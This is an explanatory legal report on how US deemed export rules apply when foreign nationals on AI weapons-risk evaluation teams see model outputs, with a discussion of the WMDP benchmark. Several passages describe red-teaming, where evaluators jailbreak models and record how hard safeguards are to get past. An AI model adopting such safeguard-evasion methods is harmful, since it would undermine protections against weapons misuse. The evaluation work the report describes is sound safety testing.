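# Deemed export rules and foreign nationals on AI weapons-risk evaluation teams

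## What a deemed export is and who counts as a foreign person

In US law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States. Suppose an American who tests AI models for a company in San Francisco asks a new model how to produce Nipah virus, a pathogen on the Commerce Department's control list. The model returns a detailed protocol, and the American lets a British colleague read it on the screen. If the protocol contains controlled information, the law treats this as an export to the United Kingdom, even though the protocol never left the United States.

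The deemed export rule controls technical knowledge when a foreign person learns it, because customs officers can stop equipment at the port but cannot inspect what a departing engineer remembers. Two agencies apply such rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), part of the State Department, administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and related items on the US Munitions List.

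The lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that both sets of rules can apply to the safety testing of AI models. Many leading biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or European Union countries, so a company that recruits the best available team will probably recruit people the deemed export rule applies to.

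An export is not in itself an offense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, Part 734 of the EAR, states that an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a license. Whether a license is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going and what the recipient will do with it. To determine whether the company needed a license for the British colleague, the legal analysis must first establish whether the protocol is controlled information, whether the colleague is a foreign person and which country counts as the destination.

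### What an evaluation consists of

A hazard-domain evaluation tests whether an AI model gives meaningful help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the biological kind, drawing on Anthropic's account of its own testing. Evaluators ask the model short-answer questions to measure its knowledge of biological weapons. They give it longer, multi-step tasks in which it designs a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafts the matching laboratory protocol. They ask it to engineer harmless organisms, as a stand-in for inventing new threats, and hold extended conversations with it about designing a weapon, to see whether its answers would make an attacker more skillful. They also try to get around the model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and record how much effort that takes.

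Besides using their own staff, AI companies hire outside evaluators, including Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and work with government bodies such as the British AI Safety Institute. Files therefore move between organizations as well as within them.

An evaluation produces prompts, model answers, grading guides and reports, which differ considerably in sensitivity. A prompt may disclose nothing, or it may reveal the expert knowledge its author needed to write a precise question. A grading guide describes a correct and complete answer, so it can contain more dangerous material than anything the model produced. For example, a weak model may fail a question about making a toxin, while the guide gives the right steps. A report can be a page of scores or include the most dangerous answers in full. Evaluators therefore have to determine document by document what they may show a foreign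 colleague.

### Export, release and the information they cover

The current EAR definitions of export, release, technology and foreign person come from a final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). Under section 734.13, an export includes "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The definition leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program, which people cannot readily read. A foreign colleague can therefore use a compiled program without a deemed export, even where reading its source code would be one.

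Under the EAR, "technology" is information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Controlled items include dangerous pathogens and toxins, so a proprietary method for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza strain is technology, but a history of the 1918 pandemic is not. Whether AI-generated text can qualify is disputed.

Under section 734.15, a release happens in one of two ways. Either a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection "reveals" technology or source code, or someone exchanges the technology with a foreign person in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary for the university's researchers, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as everyday examples. Because an inspection must reveal technology or source code to count, a British colleague in an open-plan office who stops to read the protocol on a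 screen has received a release, but one who walks past and sees only that the model scored 71 percent has not.

The ITAR definitions, in Part 120 of Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are parallel but concern military items. The controlled information is called technical data, meaning information needed to design, make, test, operate, maintain or modify a defense article. Blueprints, plans, instructions and photographs can qualify, as can software directly related to a defense article. Technical data does not include general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, or basic descriptions of what a weapon is for. Section 120.50 defines the release of technical data to a foreign person in the United States as an export, which it calls a "deemed export." Part 125 requires a license for oral, visual or documentary disclosure, whether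 in person, by telephone or by electronic means, unless an exemption applies.

The ITAR cover passwords in more detail than the EAR, which affects how a company stores its test results. Under section 120.56, a company needs authorization before it gives a foreign person a password or decryption key that would open encrypted technical data, whether or not the recipient ever opens the file. Access to the data only in encrypted form is not a release if the encryption meets the standards in section 120.54. A foreign engineer can therefore maintain a server that holds an encrypted archive of weapons-related transcripts, as long as nobody supplies the key. Under the EAR, anyone who uses access information to cause a release, to themselves or to another person, needs the same authorization that an export to that person would need.

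### Who is a foreign person

The 2018 statute behind the EAR defines a foreign person as a natural person who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or other "protected individual", and the ITAR use the same categories. The term "protected individual" comes from the part of immigration law that forbids certain kinds of hiring discrimination, and it includes refugees and people granted asylum.

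The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the deemed export rules do not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. Green card holders are therefore exempt, because the card is proof of lawful permanent residence. People granted asylum are exempt from the date of the grant, but a pending application is not enough. A work or student visa gives only temporary permission to be in the country for a particular job or course of study, and the University of Washington's *Foreign Person* entry states that people on these visas are foreign persons. The definitions make no exception for long residence or an employer's trust. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists the visas most common in technology hiring: the H-1B for specialty workers, the L-1 for transfers within a company, the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability,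 the TN for Canadians and Mexicans, the F-1 for students, including those in practical training after a degree, and the J-1 for exchange visitors.

The results can surprise a manager. An Iranian citizen who received a green card last month is a US person, so a colleague can show her controlled technology without making a deemed export. The same disclosure to a British citizen who has worked at the company for ten years on temporary visas is a deemed export, because he is still a foreign person. Taking the technology to Tehran would still be an ordinary export, even for the green card holder.

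Employers have to face the question before many of these workers arrive. A company that petitions for an H-1B worker must certify on Form I-129, the petition form, either that it needs no license to release controlled technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving access. Upadhyay warns employers against ticking this box routinely, because it is a formal statement to the government. The warning is especially relevant to evaluation teams, because an engineer may join a company to improve its search product and move a year later to testing AI models for chemical weapons risk, which involves completely different information from what the employer had in mind when it signed.

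The ITAR also classifies organizations. A company incorporated to do business in the United States is a US person, while foreign governments, their agencies and foreign companies without US incorporation are foreign persons. Employees do not take on their employer's status, so the British colleague in San Francisco remains a foreign person even if the company is a US person. If the company sends a transcript to a government institute in London, that is an ordinary export, not a deemed export.

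### Which country receives the export

Once a colleague counts as a foreign person, the country to which information is deemed exported depends on which regulations govern that information. One example is an engineer who was born in Tehran as an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in San Francisco on a TN visa.

Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, as in force on August 17, 2026, a release counts as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For this engineer that is Canada, so Iran is not considered. Under section 120.50(b) of the ITAR, a release counts as an export to "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds ..." and any country where the person holds permanent residency. Showing this engineer technical data is therefore an export to both Canada and Iran, even if the engineer has formally given up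 Iranian citizenship. The State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for exports to Iran.

In February 2022 the State Department proposed changing this in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a proposed rule meant to clarify the definitions of export and reexport. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department had concluded from experience that a disclosure to someone should not automatically count as an export to a country whose citizenship they no longer hold. The proposed rule would have counted only current citizenships and permanent residencies. Four years later the change had not reached the regulations. Part 120 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in a copy last checked for updates in February 2026, still contains the phrase "has held or holds", as does the undated copy in Lexaris, a legal database.

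Even the proposed wording would have helped only some people. Wilson Sonsini's *US State Department Proposes ITAR Revisions to Remove Prior Citizenship Status Considerations* points out that it would not have brought the ITAR fully into line with the EAR, which counts only one country for each person. An Iranian-born Canadian who still holds both citizenships would still have counted as both Iranian and Canadian under the ITAR.

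The order in which someone acquired their statuses matters under the EAR and is irrelevant under the ITAR, as a few cases make plain.

| Person working in the United States | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen on an H-1B visa, no other status | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Former Iranian citizen, now Canadian | Canada | Iran and Canada |
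| Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom | United Kingdom | India and United Kingdom |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Iranian citizen with a US green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

Neither provision mentions place of birth. A person who was born in Tehran to Canadian parents and never held Iranian citizenship is not Iranian under either rule. An employer that asks only where someone was born can wrongly treat them as a national of that country or miss a nationality that does count.

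### Information outside the rules

Anyone may discuss much of biology, chemistry and weapons history with anyone. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology is "published", and so outside the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. This can happen through open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, conferences that the interested public can attend or public websites. A manuscript on its way to a journal also counts if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. If the model in San Francisco had only reproduced a protocol from an open-access paper, the American could have shown it to the British colleague without concern under the EAR.

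The ITAR equivalent, "public domain", is narrower. Section 120.34 covers information that is generally accessible through bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. It does not specifically list internet posting. It does cover public release in any form, but only after the responsible government department has approved the release.

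The EAR do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. Section 734.8 defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Companies can qualify for this exclusion as well as universities. It covers only what comes out of the research, so controlled technology given to a researcher as an input stays controlled. The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research applies only to research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so companies cannot use it.

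Hazard-domain evaluations fit this exclusion poorly. In a note to section 734.8, BIS explains that technology becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. A responsible AI company that finds a working route to a toxin in its model's output will withhold it, and that decision makes the information subject to the EAR if it counts as technology. The company can publish its scores and general conclusions and discuss them with anyone, but it can't share the withheld transcripts as freely. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly conclude that confidential test results would generally not qualify for the exclusions under either regime.

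Review before publication can also keep research from counting as intended for publication. The EAR make exceptions for private reviews that protect patent rights and for sponsors' checks that their own proprietary information has not been included by mistake. A safety officer's review to remove hazardous passages serves neither purpose, and the researchers are no longer free to publish what the officer removes. The EAR are more lenient about government review. Research voluntarily submitted to the US government for review still counts as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls.

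### Penalties

Civil liability for an unlicensed export is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if everyone involved acted in good faith and had never heard of deemed exports. Under the EAR, this follows from the difference between the criminal and civil parts of the *Penalties* provision, 50 U.S.C. 4819. The criminal part applies to a person who "willfully" commits a violation, and carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil part allows the Secretary of Commerce to impose a penalty "for each violation" and requires no particular state of mind. Good faith can still affect the amount, because the statute allows the department to consider the violator's culpability and any cooperation in disclosing what happened.

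The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum to $374,474, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The fixed sum is probably the one that matters to an evaluation team, because a conversation between colleagues has no obvious price. It can also apply many times over, since a month of testing may involve dozens of separate disclosures. The department can also revoke a company's licenses or bar it from exporting controlled items. People other than the one who made the disclosure can be liable too, because the law forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act, which is broad enough to cover a manager who signs off on the team's membership.

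ITAR civil penalties are also strict, and higher. The State Department set the current amounts in its *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment*. The main penalty is $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Raises Fines Because Inflation Hits Everything*. These amounts would normally have risen in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data needed to calculate the increase. Office of Management and Budget Director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts. The freeze covers both departments' export penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

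Settlements can far exceed these sums when violations accumulate. Upadhyay cites Boeing's agreement to pay $51 million over export violations that included unauthorized transfers of defense technical data to foreign persons. The other two cases Upadhyay lists, a $300 million penalty for the disk-drive maker Seagate and more than $140 million for the chip-design software company Cadence, arose from sales to foreign customers, so they are a poor guide to the penalty for a disclosure between two colleagues in one office.

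## Whether a model's answers can be controlled data: the Law Reform Institute's test

A company can be penalized when an employee shows a colleague a model's answer only if that answer is controlled information. Regulators defined "technology" and "technical data" with blueprints and manuals in mind, and neither definition mentions AI. The Law Reform Institute, whose president and managing director are both former State Department attorneys, tested whether commercial models already produce information that meets the ITAR definition of technical data. It reported the results in a 2025 Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

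### The test and its limits

The Institute questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles on the US Munitions List. It asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks. To judge the answers, it worked with an ITAR expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC. These analyses help the State Department decide whether an item belongs on the Munitions List or falls under another agency's rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

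The Institute asked plain questions, so its result probably understates what a determined user could obtain. It cites research in which professional red-teamers, people paid to attack a model's defenses, got past them more than 70 percent of the time. Evaluators jailbreak models as part of their job, so they may well see more technical data than the Institute did.

The Institute calls the test a proof of concept. It did not benchmark the models comprehensively, and nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy. Accuracy matters legally because a design that would not work could hardly be information required to make a weapon. An expert can spot a crude mistake by reading the answer but could miss a wrong dimension or an unsuitable material.

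The Institute also withheld the categories it tested, to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR. That precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the questions involved chemical and biological agents, which make up only one of the Munitions List's 21 categories. A model that produced technical data in one category may have produced none in the others. The expert's view is an informed opinion, and a formal determination would have to come from DDTC.

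The test also did not cover the EAR, and the Institute reports no equivalent test for those rules. A protocol for growing a listed pathogen is more likely to fall under the EAR than the ITAR, unless someone has modified the pathogen for military use.

### Why authorship may not matter

The Institute is confident that existing law can cover AI outputs because of how the definitions are worded. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. Information that meets the definition is technical data whether an engineer wrote it, an assistant photocopied it from a blueprint, or a model assembled it. The Institute reads the EAR definition of technology the same way.

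The text of the EAR supports this reading. The definition, which appears in *Technology Definitions* from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, covers information "in any tangible or intangible form" and gives written communications, diagrams, formulae and tables as examples. A model's reply is a written communication in the ordinary sense. The examples also include "models", but this adds little support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters did not have today's AI in mind.

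There is also a practical argument for treating a model's answers as controlled data, since a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system helps a weapons builder equally whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot. Lawyers already apply similar reasoning to other computer-generated material. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a training dataset may be technical data if it incorporates simulation outputs based on controlled mission scenarios. The comparison is imperfect, because the simulation started with controlled information, whereas a commercial model may have learned only from public text.

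### Why public training data does not settle the question

Both sets of rules exclude public information, and developers train their models on a lot of public text. The Institute accepts that many outputs repeat public information and so fall outside the rules, but it gives three reasons why the exclusions do not cover every output.

Most importantly, a model can combine scattered public facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate beyond them, and so produce information that nobody has published. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same argument about biology, writing that new combinations "may constitute new controlled information." Two of those three authors run the Institute, so their paper is not independent support.

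However, combining published steps and extrapolating from them may have different legal consequences. Suppose a model takes ten steps from ten open-access papers and puts them in working order. The American in San Francisco may read all ten papers aloud to the British colleague, so only the selection and sequence are new. Neither agency appears to have ruled on whether a model's arrangement of published steps can count as controlled information. If the model also supplies an eleventh step that none of the papers contains, the company cannot point to any publication of that step, and the Institute's argument is much stronger.

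The Institute also argues that the ITAR exclusion for public information is narrower than the EAR one. Information that a model repeats from a web page may therefore be "published" under the EAR but not in the "public domain" under the ITAR.

Finally, the Institute argues that a model's answers do not become public just because anyone can use the model. A reply goes only to the person who prompted it, and publication requires general availability. This is right, but it rebuts only the defense that public access to a model makes its answers public. If the reply repeats a published paper, the information was already public, even though the reply was private. A company can't use the public-access defense for an unreleased model, because the public has no access to it.

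To rely on the exclusions for a particular transcript, evaluators therefore have to find the same information in print. The Institute notes that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes hours of expert analysis, and it considers current automated systems unable to do this reliably.

### What "required" leaves out

Under the EAR, information can be technology without being *controlled* technology. DTSA shows that the General Technology Note and the control list determine what is controlled. The definition of technology uses the word "necessary", while the General Technology Note controls technology "required" for listed items. Part 772 of the EAR limits "required" to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

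That wording suits machines with measurable performance better than it suits viruses, but it could still leave much of an evaluation transcript uncontrolled. Growing Nipah virus involves sterile technique and healthy cell cultures, as does much ordinary virology, so a model's advice on those subjects is probably not "required" technology. Advice on steps specific to producing Nipah virus probably is, and that is the advice a company most needs a specialist to read.

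Mayer Brown uses the same word to criticize the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreign persons access to two of its models. The firm notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary or required. Anyone who claims that a single answer is controlled technology must also identify such an item. This is often easy in an evaluation because the item appears in the question, as when an evaluator asks how to make ricin.

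Cyber evaluations are harder to classify. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) gives equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks as an example of items the EAR cover. The definition could apply to an answer that points out a flaw in a hospital's website only if the answer helped someone develop or use a controlled item of that kind.

### Doubts among lawyers, and no ruling from the agencies

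Lawyers outside the Institute are more cautious, though they disagree more about models than about answers. Rozenshtein writes that the EAR definition "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models," but considers a model's weights a better fit for export control. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Mayer Brown objects mainly to treating a whole model, or remote access to one, as something the rules already cover. The firm does not deny that particular outputs could qualify. It suggests a narrower reading of the June letter, in which BIS was trying to address what the models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models generally.

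The Constitution may also limit export controls on model outputs. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) accept that the First Amendment may give these outputs some protection, though they see limits to that protection. It is unclear how much it would help a company whose employee read a toxin protocol in a private office, since the company was not trying to tell the public anything.

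Another objection is that controlling American models' answers achieves little if a Chinese model gives the same ones. The Institute agrees that the government should take comparable foreign models into account. The EAR already allow BIS to remove or modify a control when a comparable item is available from foreign sources, but BIS assesses availability item by item, and the control applies until it has done so.

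Guidance from BIS or DDTC could settle much of this, but neither agency appears to have published any on model outputs by December 2026. A 2024 white paper on AI and national security law by the law firm Steptoe already had a section on controls on training data and outputs. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written after the June letter, the Institute was still asking for a clear published framework, so that companies would not have to infer the rules from orders sent to single firms. It said that outputs can be controlled "in some cases", depending on the individual transaction.

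BIS issued a major AI rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists measures on advanced chips and the data centers that use them, along with the repeal of a January 2025 rule. None of these measures addresses model outputs. The repeal removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A model's answers can still be controlled, because their status never depended on that entry. An answer about ricin, for example, still has to be compared with the entries for toxins and the technology to produce them.

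### Who exports when an employee prompts the model

If a model's answer is controlled information, someone has to be responsible for exporting it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States." The ITAR use the word without defining it. In its Just Security article, the Institute considers a user in China who prompts an American model. The user receives the information and so cannot be its exporter. The Institute finds it most defensible to treat the company that developed and deployed the model as the exporter, because that company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. It limits this conclusion to closed models, whose weights stay with the developer.

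A company can check its own employees' immigration status, whereas members of the public can lie about who and where they are. In other respects the risk is greater with employees. An unreleased model may be more capable than the public version and may lack its safeguards, so an employee can obtain controlled information without having to get around them.

Suppose the British colleague sits alone at a terminal and asks such a model how to produce Nipah virus. If the answer contains controlled technology, a release occurs when he inspects it on the screen, and on the Institute's reasoning the company is the exporter because it gave him access. If an American colleague runs the prompt and turns the screen toward him, the American has made the release and could be liable too. The Institute reasons similarly that when an engineer emails technical drawings to an overseas facility, the exporter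 is the engineer or the engineer's employer.

The EAR definition of an exporter fits these cases awkwardly because it refers to sending items out of the United States, and in a deemed export nothing leaves. The company may also have exported information that nobody there knew until the model produced it. Ignorance would not prevent a civil penalty, because liability is strict. The Institute concludes that, for the same reason, a developer is not automatically excused when a user jailbreaks its model. An evaluation team would have an even weaker excuse, since its job is to ask the questions most likely to produce such information.

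The company may not know which agency's permission it needs. The Institute points out in Just Security that a lab cannot always tell in advance whether an output will be EAR technology or ITAR technical data. A question about a natural pathogen may lead the model to suggest a military modification partway through its answer, and the foreign colleague will have read the suggestion before the company knows which rules apply.

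Possible liability also gives companies a reason to test what a model will reveal before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if a public model gave controlled biological information to foreign citizens, the developer or deployer could be responsible for a deemed export. The testing could itself cause a deemed export if the model gave such information to a foreign citizen on the test team.

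### The WMDP benchmark and its filtered questions

A test can avoid part of this problem by using only questions that contain no controlled information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first release contained 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version has 3,668 questions.

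The team sorted knowledge by how hazardous it was and wrote questions about the middle of the range, leaving out harmless general facts and the most dangerous material, such as instructions for making smallpox. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it, or a component of it. One example is reverse genetics, which includes methods for reconstructing viruses.

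Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with both the ITAR and the EAR. The abstract of the first release describes the questions as "stringently filtered to eliminate sensitive & export-controlled information." *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project, also reports that the team closely followed export control law with guidance from counsel. The scientists and the lawyers applied different standards. The regulations may not cover a dangerous fact that appears in an open journal, and they can cover information that is of little use to an attacker.

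Publishing the questions gave researchers a common test. Li and colleagues explain that evaluations of hazardous capabilities had until then been private and limited to a narrow range of scenarios. Researchers can use WMDP to compare methods of unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. In the team's experiment, unlearning reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, while guessing would score 25 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. More than two years later, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP to compare unlearning methods.

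If the lawyers' assessment was right, publication also allows an American on the team to discuss every question and its correct answer with a British or Iranian colleague without making a deemed export. That is rarely true of a company's private prompts and grading guides.

WMDP's filtering and multiple-choice format also leave much untested. A model chooses one of four options, so it never has to write a protocol. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. Under the Institute's argument, combining public facts in this way can also produce controlled information. If a team asks the model to explain its choice at length, the explanation is new even though the question is public, so it is again legally uncertain whether the answer is controlled.

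Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions predict performance on more dangerous ones, using 122 biology questions they had removed as sensitive and kept as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions are a useful proxy, but it comes from one small model, in one field, with the same multiple-choice format. It does not establish that WMDP scores predict whether a model can write a working protocol. To learn that, a company has to ask the model for the protocol and have a specialist read the answer.

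## A biological or chemical evaluation under the Commerce Department's rules

Suppose the company in San Francisco gives this work to a team of five: a US citizen, an Iranian-born green card holder, a Canadian, a Brazilian and a Chinese national, the last three on temporary visas. They will test whether a new model can explain how to produce listed viruses, toxins and chemicals. Assume the model's answers can count as technology, as the Law Reform Institute argues, and that nobody has published the same information. Whether the company needs a license under the EAR depends on which substance a document concerns and who on the team sees it.

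### Where an evaluation can release technology

Prompts, testing protocols, results and reports can all contain controlled technology, so Bloomfield and colleagues argue that one round of testing could require several authorizations. A document causes a deemed export only when a foreign person learns technology from it.

The team starts by writing prompts. If the Brazilian writes a question about producing a toxin from his own knowledge, no technology is released to him, because nobody has told him anything. If the US citizen explains a production method to help him phrase the question, she has released technology to him. He can explain the same method to her freely, since she is not a foreign person, but if the Chinese colleague is listening, he has made a deemed export to China. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian who designs prompts to elicit a protocol for making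 ricin. Writing such a prompt would not by itself release anything to the Canadian, but reading the model's reply could.

The grading guide contains the correct answers, so showing it to a foreign national can release technology before testing begins. Once testing begins, anyone who reads the model's replies may receive technology, including someone who opens the log weeks later. Transcripts attached to notes on which wording got past a safeguard may contain instructions for making a pathogen, although the notes themselves do not.

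Releases during scoring are easy to overlook because much of the scoring happens in conversation. A specialist who tells the Canadian why the model's third step would fail may release more than the model did, because her correction supplies a step that works. The final report may also repeat the most serious answers in full.

The risk continues after the evaluators report their findings. Engineers who build a filter to block dangerous answers may need examples of those answers to train it, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that work on safeguards can involve further transfers. This work may also involve employees whose immigration status nobody checked for the evaluation.

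### The control-list entries

To find out which of these releases need a license, the company has to match the information to an entry on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how the entries are numbered. In 1C351, the 1 stands for materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the C marks a material. Technology entries have an E instead. The last three digits fall between 300 and 399, the range for chemical and biological controls.

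The main technology entry, 1E001, falls outside the 300s, so a company that searched only those entries would miss it. BIS numbers an entry by its highest-ranking reason for control, and 1E001 covers technology for many kinds of material, some of which BIS controls for national security reasons. The table below lists the most important entries as they appear in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The last column gives the part of the country chart that applies to each.

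| Entry | What it covers | Chemical and biological column |
|---|---|---|
| 1C350 | 84 precursor chemicals, used to make chemical weapons | 2 |
| 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens, and toxins | 2, but also 1 for ricin and saxitoxin |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms linked to listed pathogens and toxins | 2, but also 1 for genetic elements of ricin and saxitoxin |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens | 2 |
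| 1E001 | Technology to develop or produce any of the above | Same as the item |
| 1E350 | Technology for plants that make the precursor chemicals | 2 |
| 1E351 | Technology for disposing of any of the above | Same as the item |
| 1E355 | Technology to produce four other toxic chemicals, including phosgene | None |

1C351 is probably the entry that will apply most often to a biological evaluation. It lists 59 viruses or groups of viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins or groups of toxins, and two fungi. Nipah virus, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax are on the list. The entry covers listed agents "regardless of quantity or attenuation", so a weakened strain is controlled even where public health rules exempt it. Evaluators who use a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one therefore avoid this control only if the stand-in is an unlisted organism rather than a weakened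 strain of a listed pathogen.

Vaccines have a separate entry, which 1E001 excludes, so the company can let the Brazilian read a model's advice on formulating a vaccine without a license under 1E001. If the advice also explains how to grow the live virus, that part may be technology for producing a listed pathogen.

Genetic design tasks are harder to classify because entry 1C353 covers physical things such as plasmids and modified organisms, while a sequence on a screen is information. The sequence is controlled, if at all, as technology to develop or produce one of those things. Any gene specific to a listed virus brings a genetic element under 1C353. For bacteria and fungi, the gene must also pose a significant hazard or be able to create or increase the ability to cause disease.

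Two provisions of the regulations differ slightly on which pathogen technology is controlled. Entry 1E001 covers development and production, while section 742.2, which sets out the license requirements, mentions production and disposal. A cautious company would follow the broader wording in entry 1E001, because a model that redesigns a virus is arguably helping to develop one.

Neither provision covers the use of a pathogen. An answer about storing a virus may therefore fall under EAR99, the class for items that no entry describes, which seldom need a license. Answers about weapons may instead come under the State Department's rules. Controls on equipment are broader, with separate entries for technology for the development, production or use of listed equipment that can make biological agents. However, the EAR define "use" as all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul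 and refurbishing, so a tip on running a machine probably does not qualify by itself.

The Commerce Department's chemical entries mainly cover precursors. Nerve agents such as sarin are on the Munitions List, so when a model explains how to make both a precursor and the agent itself, the first part of its answer may fall under the EAR and the second under the ITAR. Entry 1E355 covers technology for producing phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. Its license requirement based on the Chemical Weapons Convention applies only to countries outside that treaty, except Israel and Taiwan. Canada, Brazil and China are all parties, so 1E355 alone would not require a license for any of the three foreign evaluators.

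### From the entry to the country chart

Part 738 explains how to decide whether a license is needed. The exporter finds the entry, notes each reason for control and its chart column, and then checks those columns in the row for the destination, which here is the foreign colleague's country. An X means the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies, while a blank means that particular reason for control does not require one.

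Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, chemical and biological column 1 requires a license for every destination, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom". It now covers only ricin, saxitoxin, their genetic elements and the related technology. Column 2 requires a license for every destination outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. Column 3 concerns certain medical products and is unlikely to matter here.

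Entry 1E001 also lists antiterrorism as a reason for control. Those controls target Iran, North Korea and Syria, so they add no restrictions for the Canadian, the Brazilian or the Chinese national.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart* has 16 columns covering all the reasons for control. Canada has an X in two of them, Brazil in 11 and China in 13. These totals give a rough idea of how freely the United States exports to each country, but a company has to check the column for the technology in question. For example, one of Canada's two X's is in Column 1.

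### The five-person team

Applied to the team, the chart gives these results for a production protocol under 1E001.

| Team member | Nipah virus or a listed precursor chemical (Column 2) | Ricin or saxitoxin (Column 1) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Iranian-born green card holder | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Canadian | No license needed | License needed |
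| Brazilian | License needed | License needed |
| Chinese national | License needed, with extra review | License needed, with extra review |

The company does not need to check the chart for the US citizen or the green card holder, because neither is a foreign person. If the Iranian-born evaluator had only a work visa and no later citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere, the destination would be Iran. The chart has no ordinary row for Iran and refers exporters to the embargo rules in Part 746.

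The Canadian can work on nearly all of the biological test without a license, but needs one for the questions on ricin and saxitoxin. Those toxins are obvious subjects for such a test, so a company that treats Canadians as generally exempt could easily miss this requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a Canadian prompt designer in this position. They say that license-free treatment for Australia Group members covers "certain" biological technologies, and ricin production is not one of them.

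Brazil participates in international arrangements on missile technology and nuclear supplies, but it does not belong to the Australia Group, so the Brazilian needs a license for both kinds of protocol. If he later became a permanent resident of Canada, the EAR would treat Canada as the destination, and the company could show him the Nipah protocol without a license, even though his knowledge of viruses would be the same.

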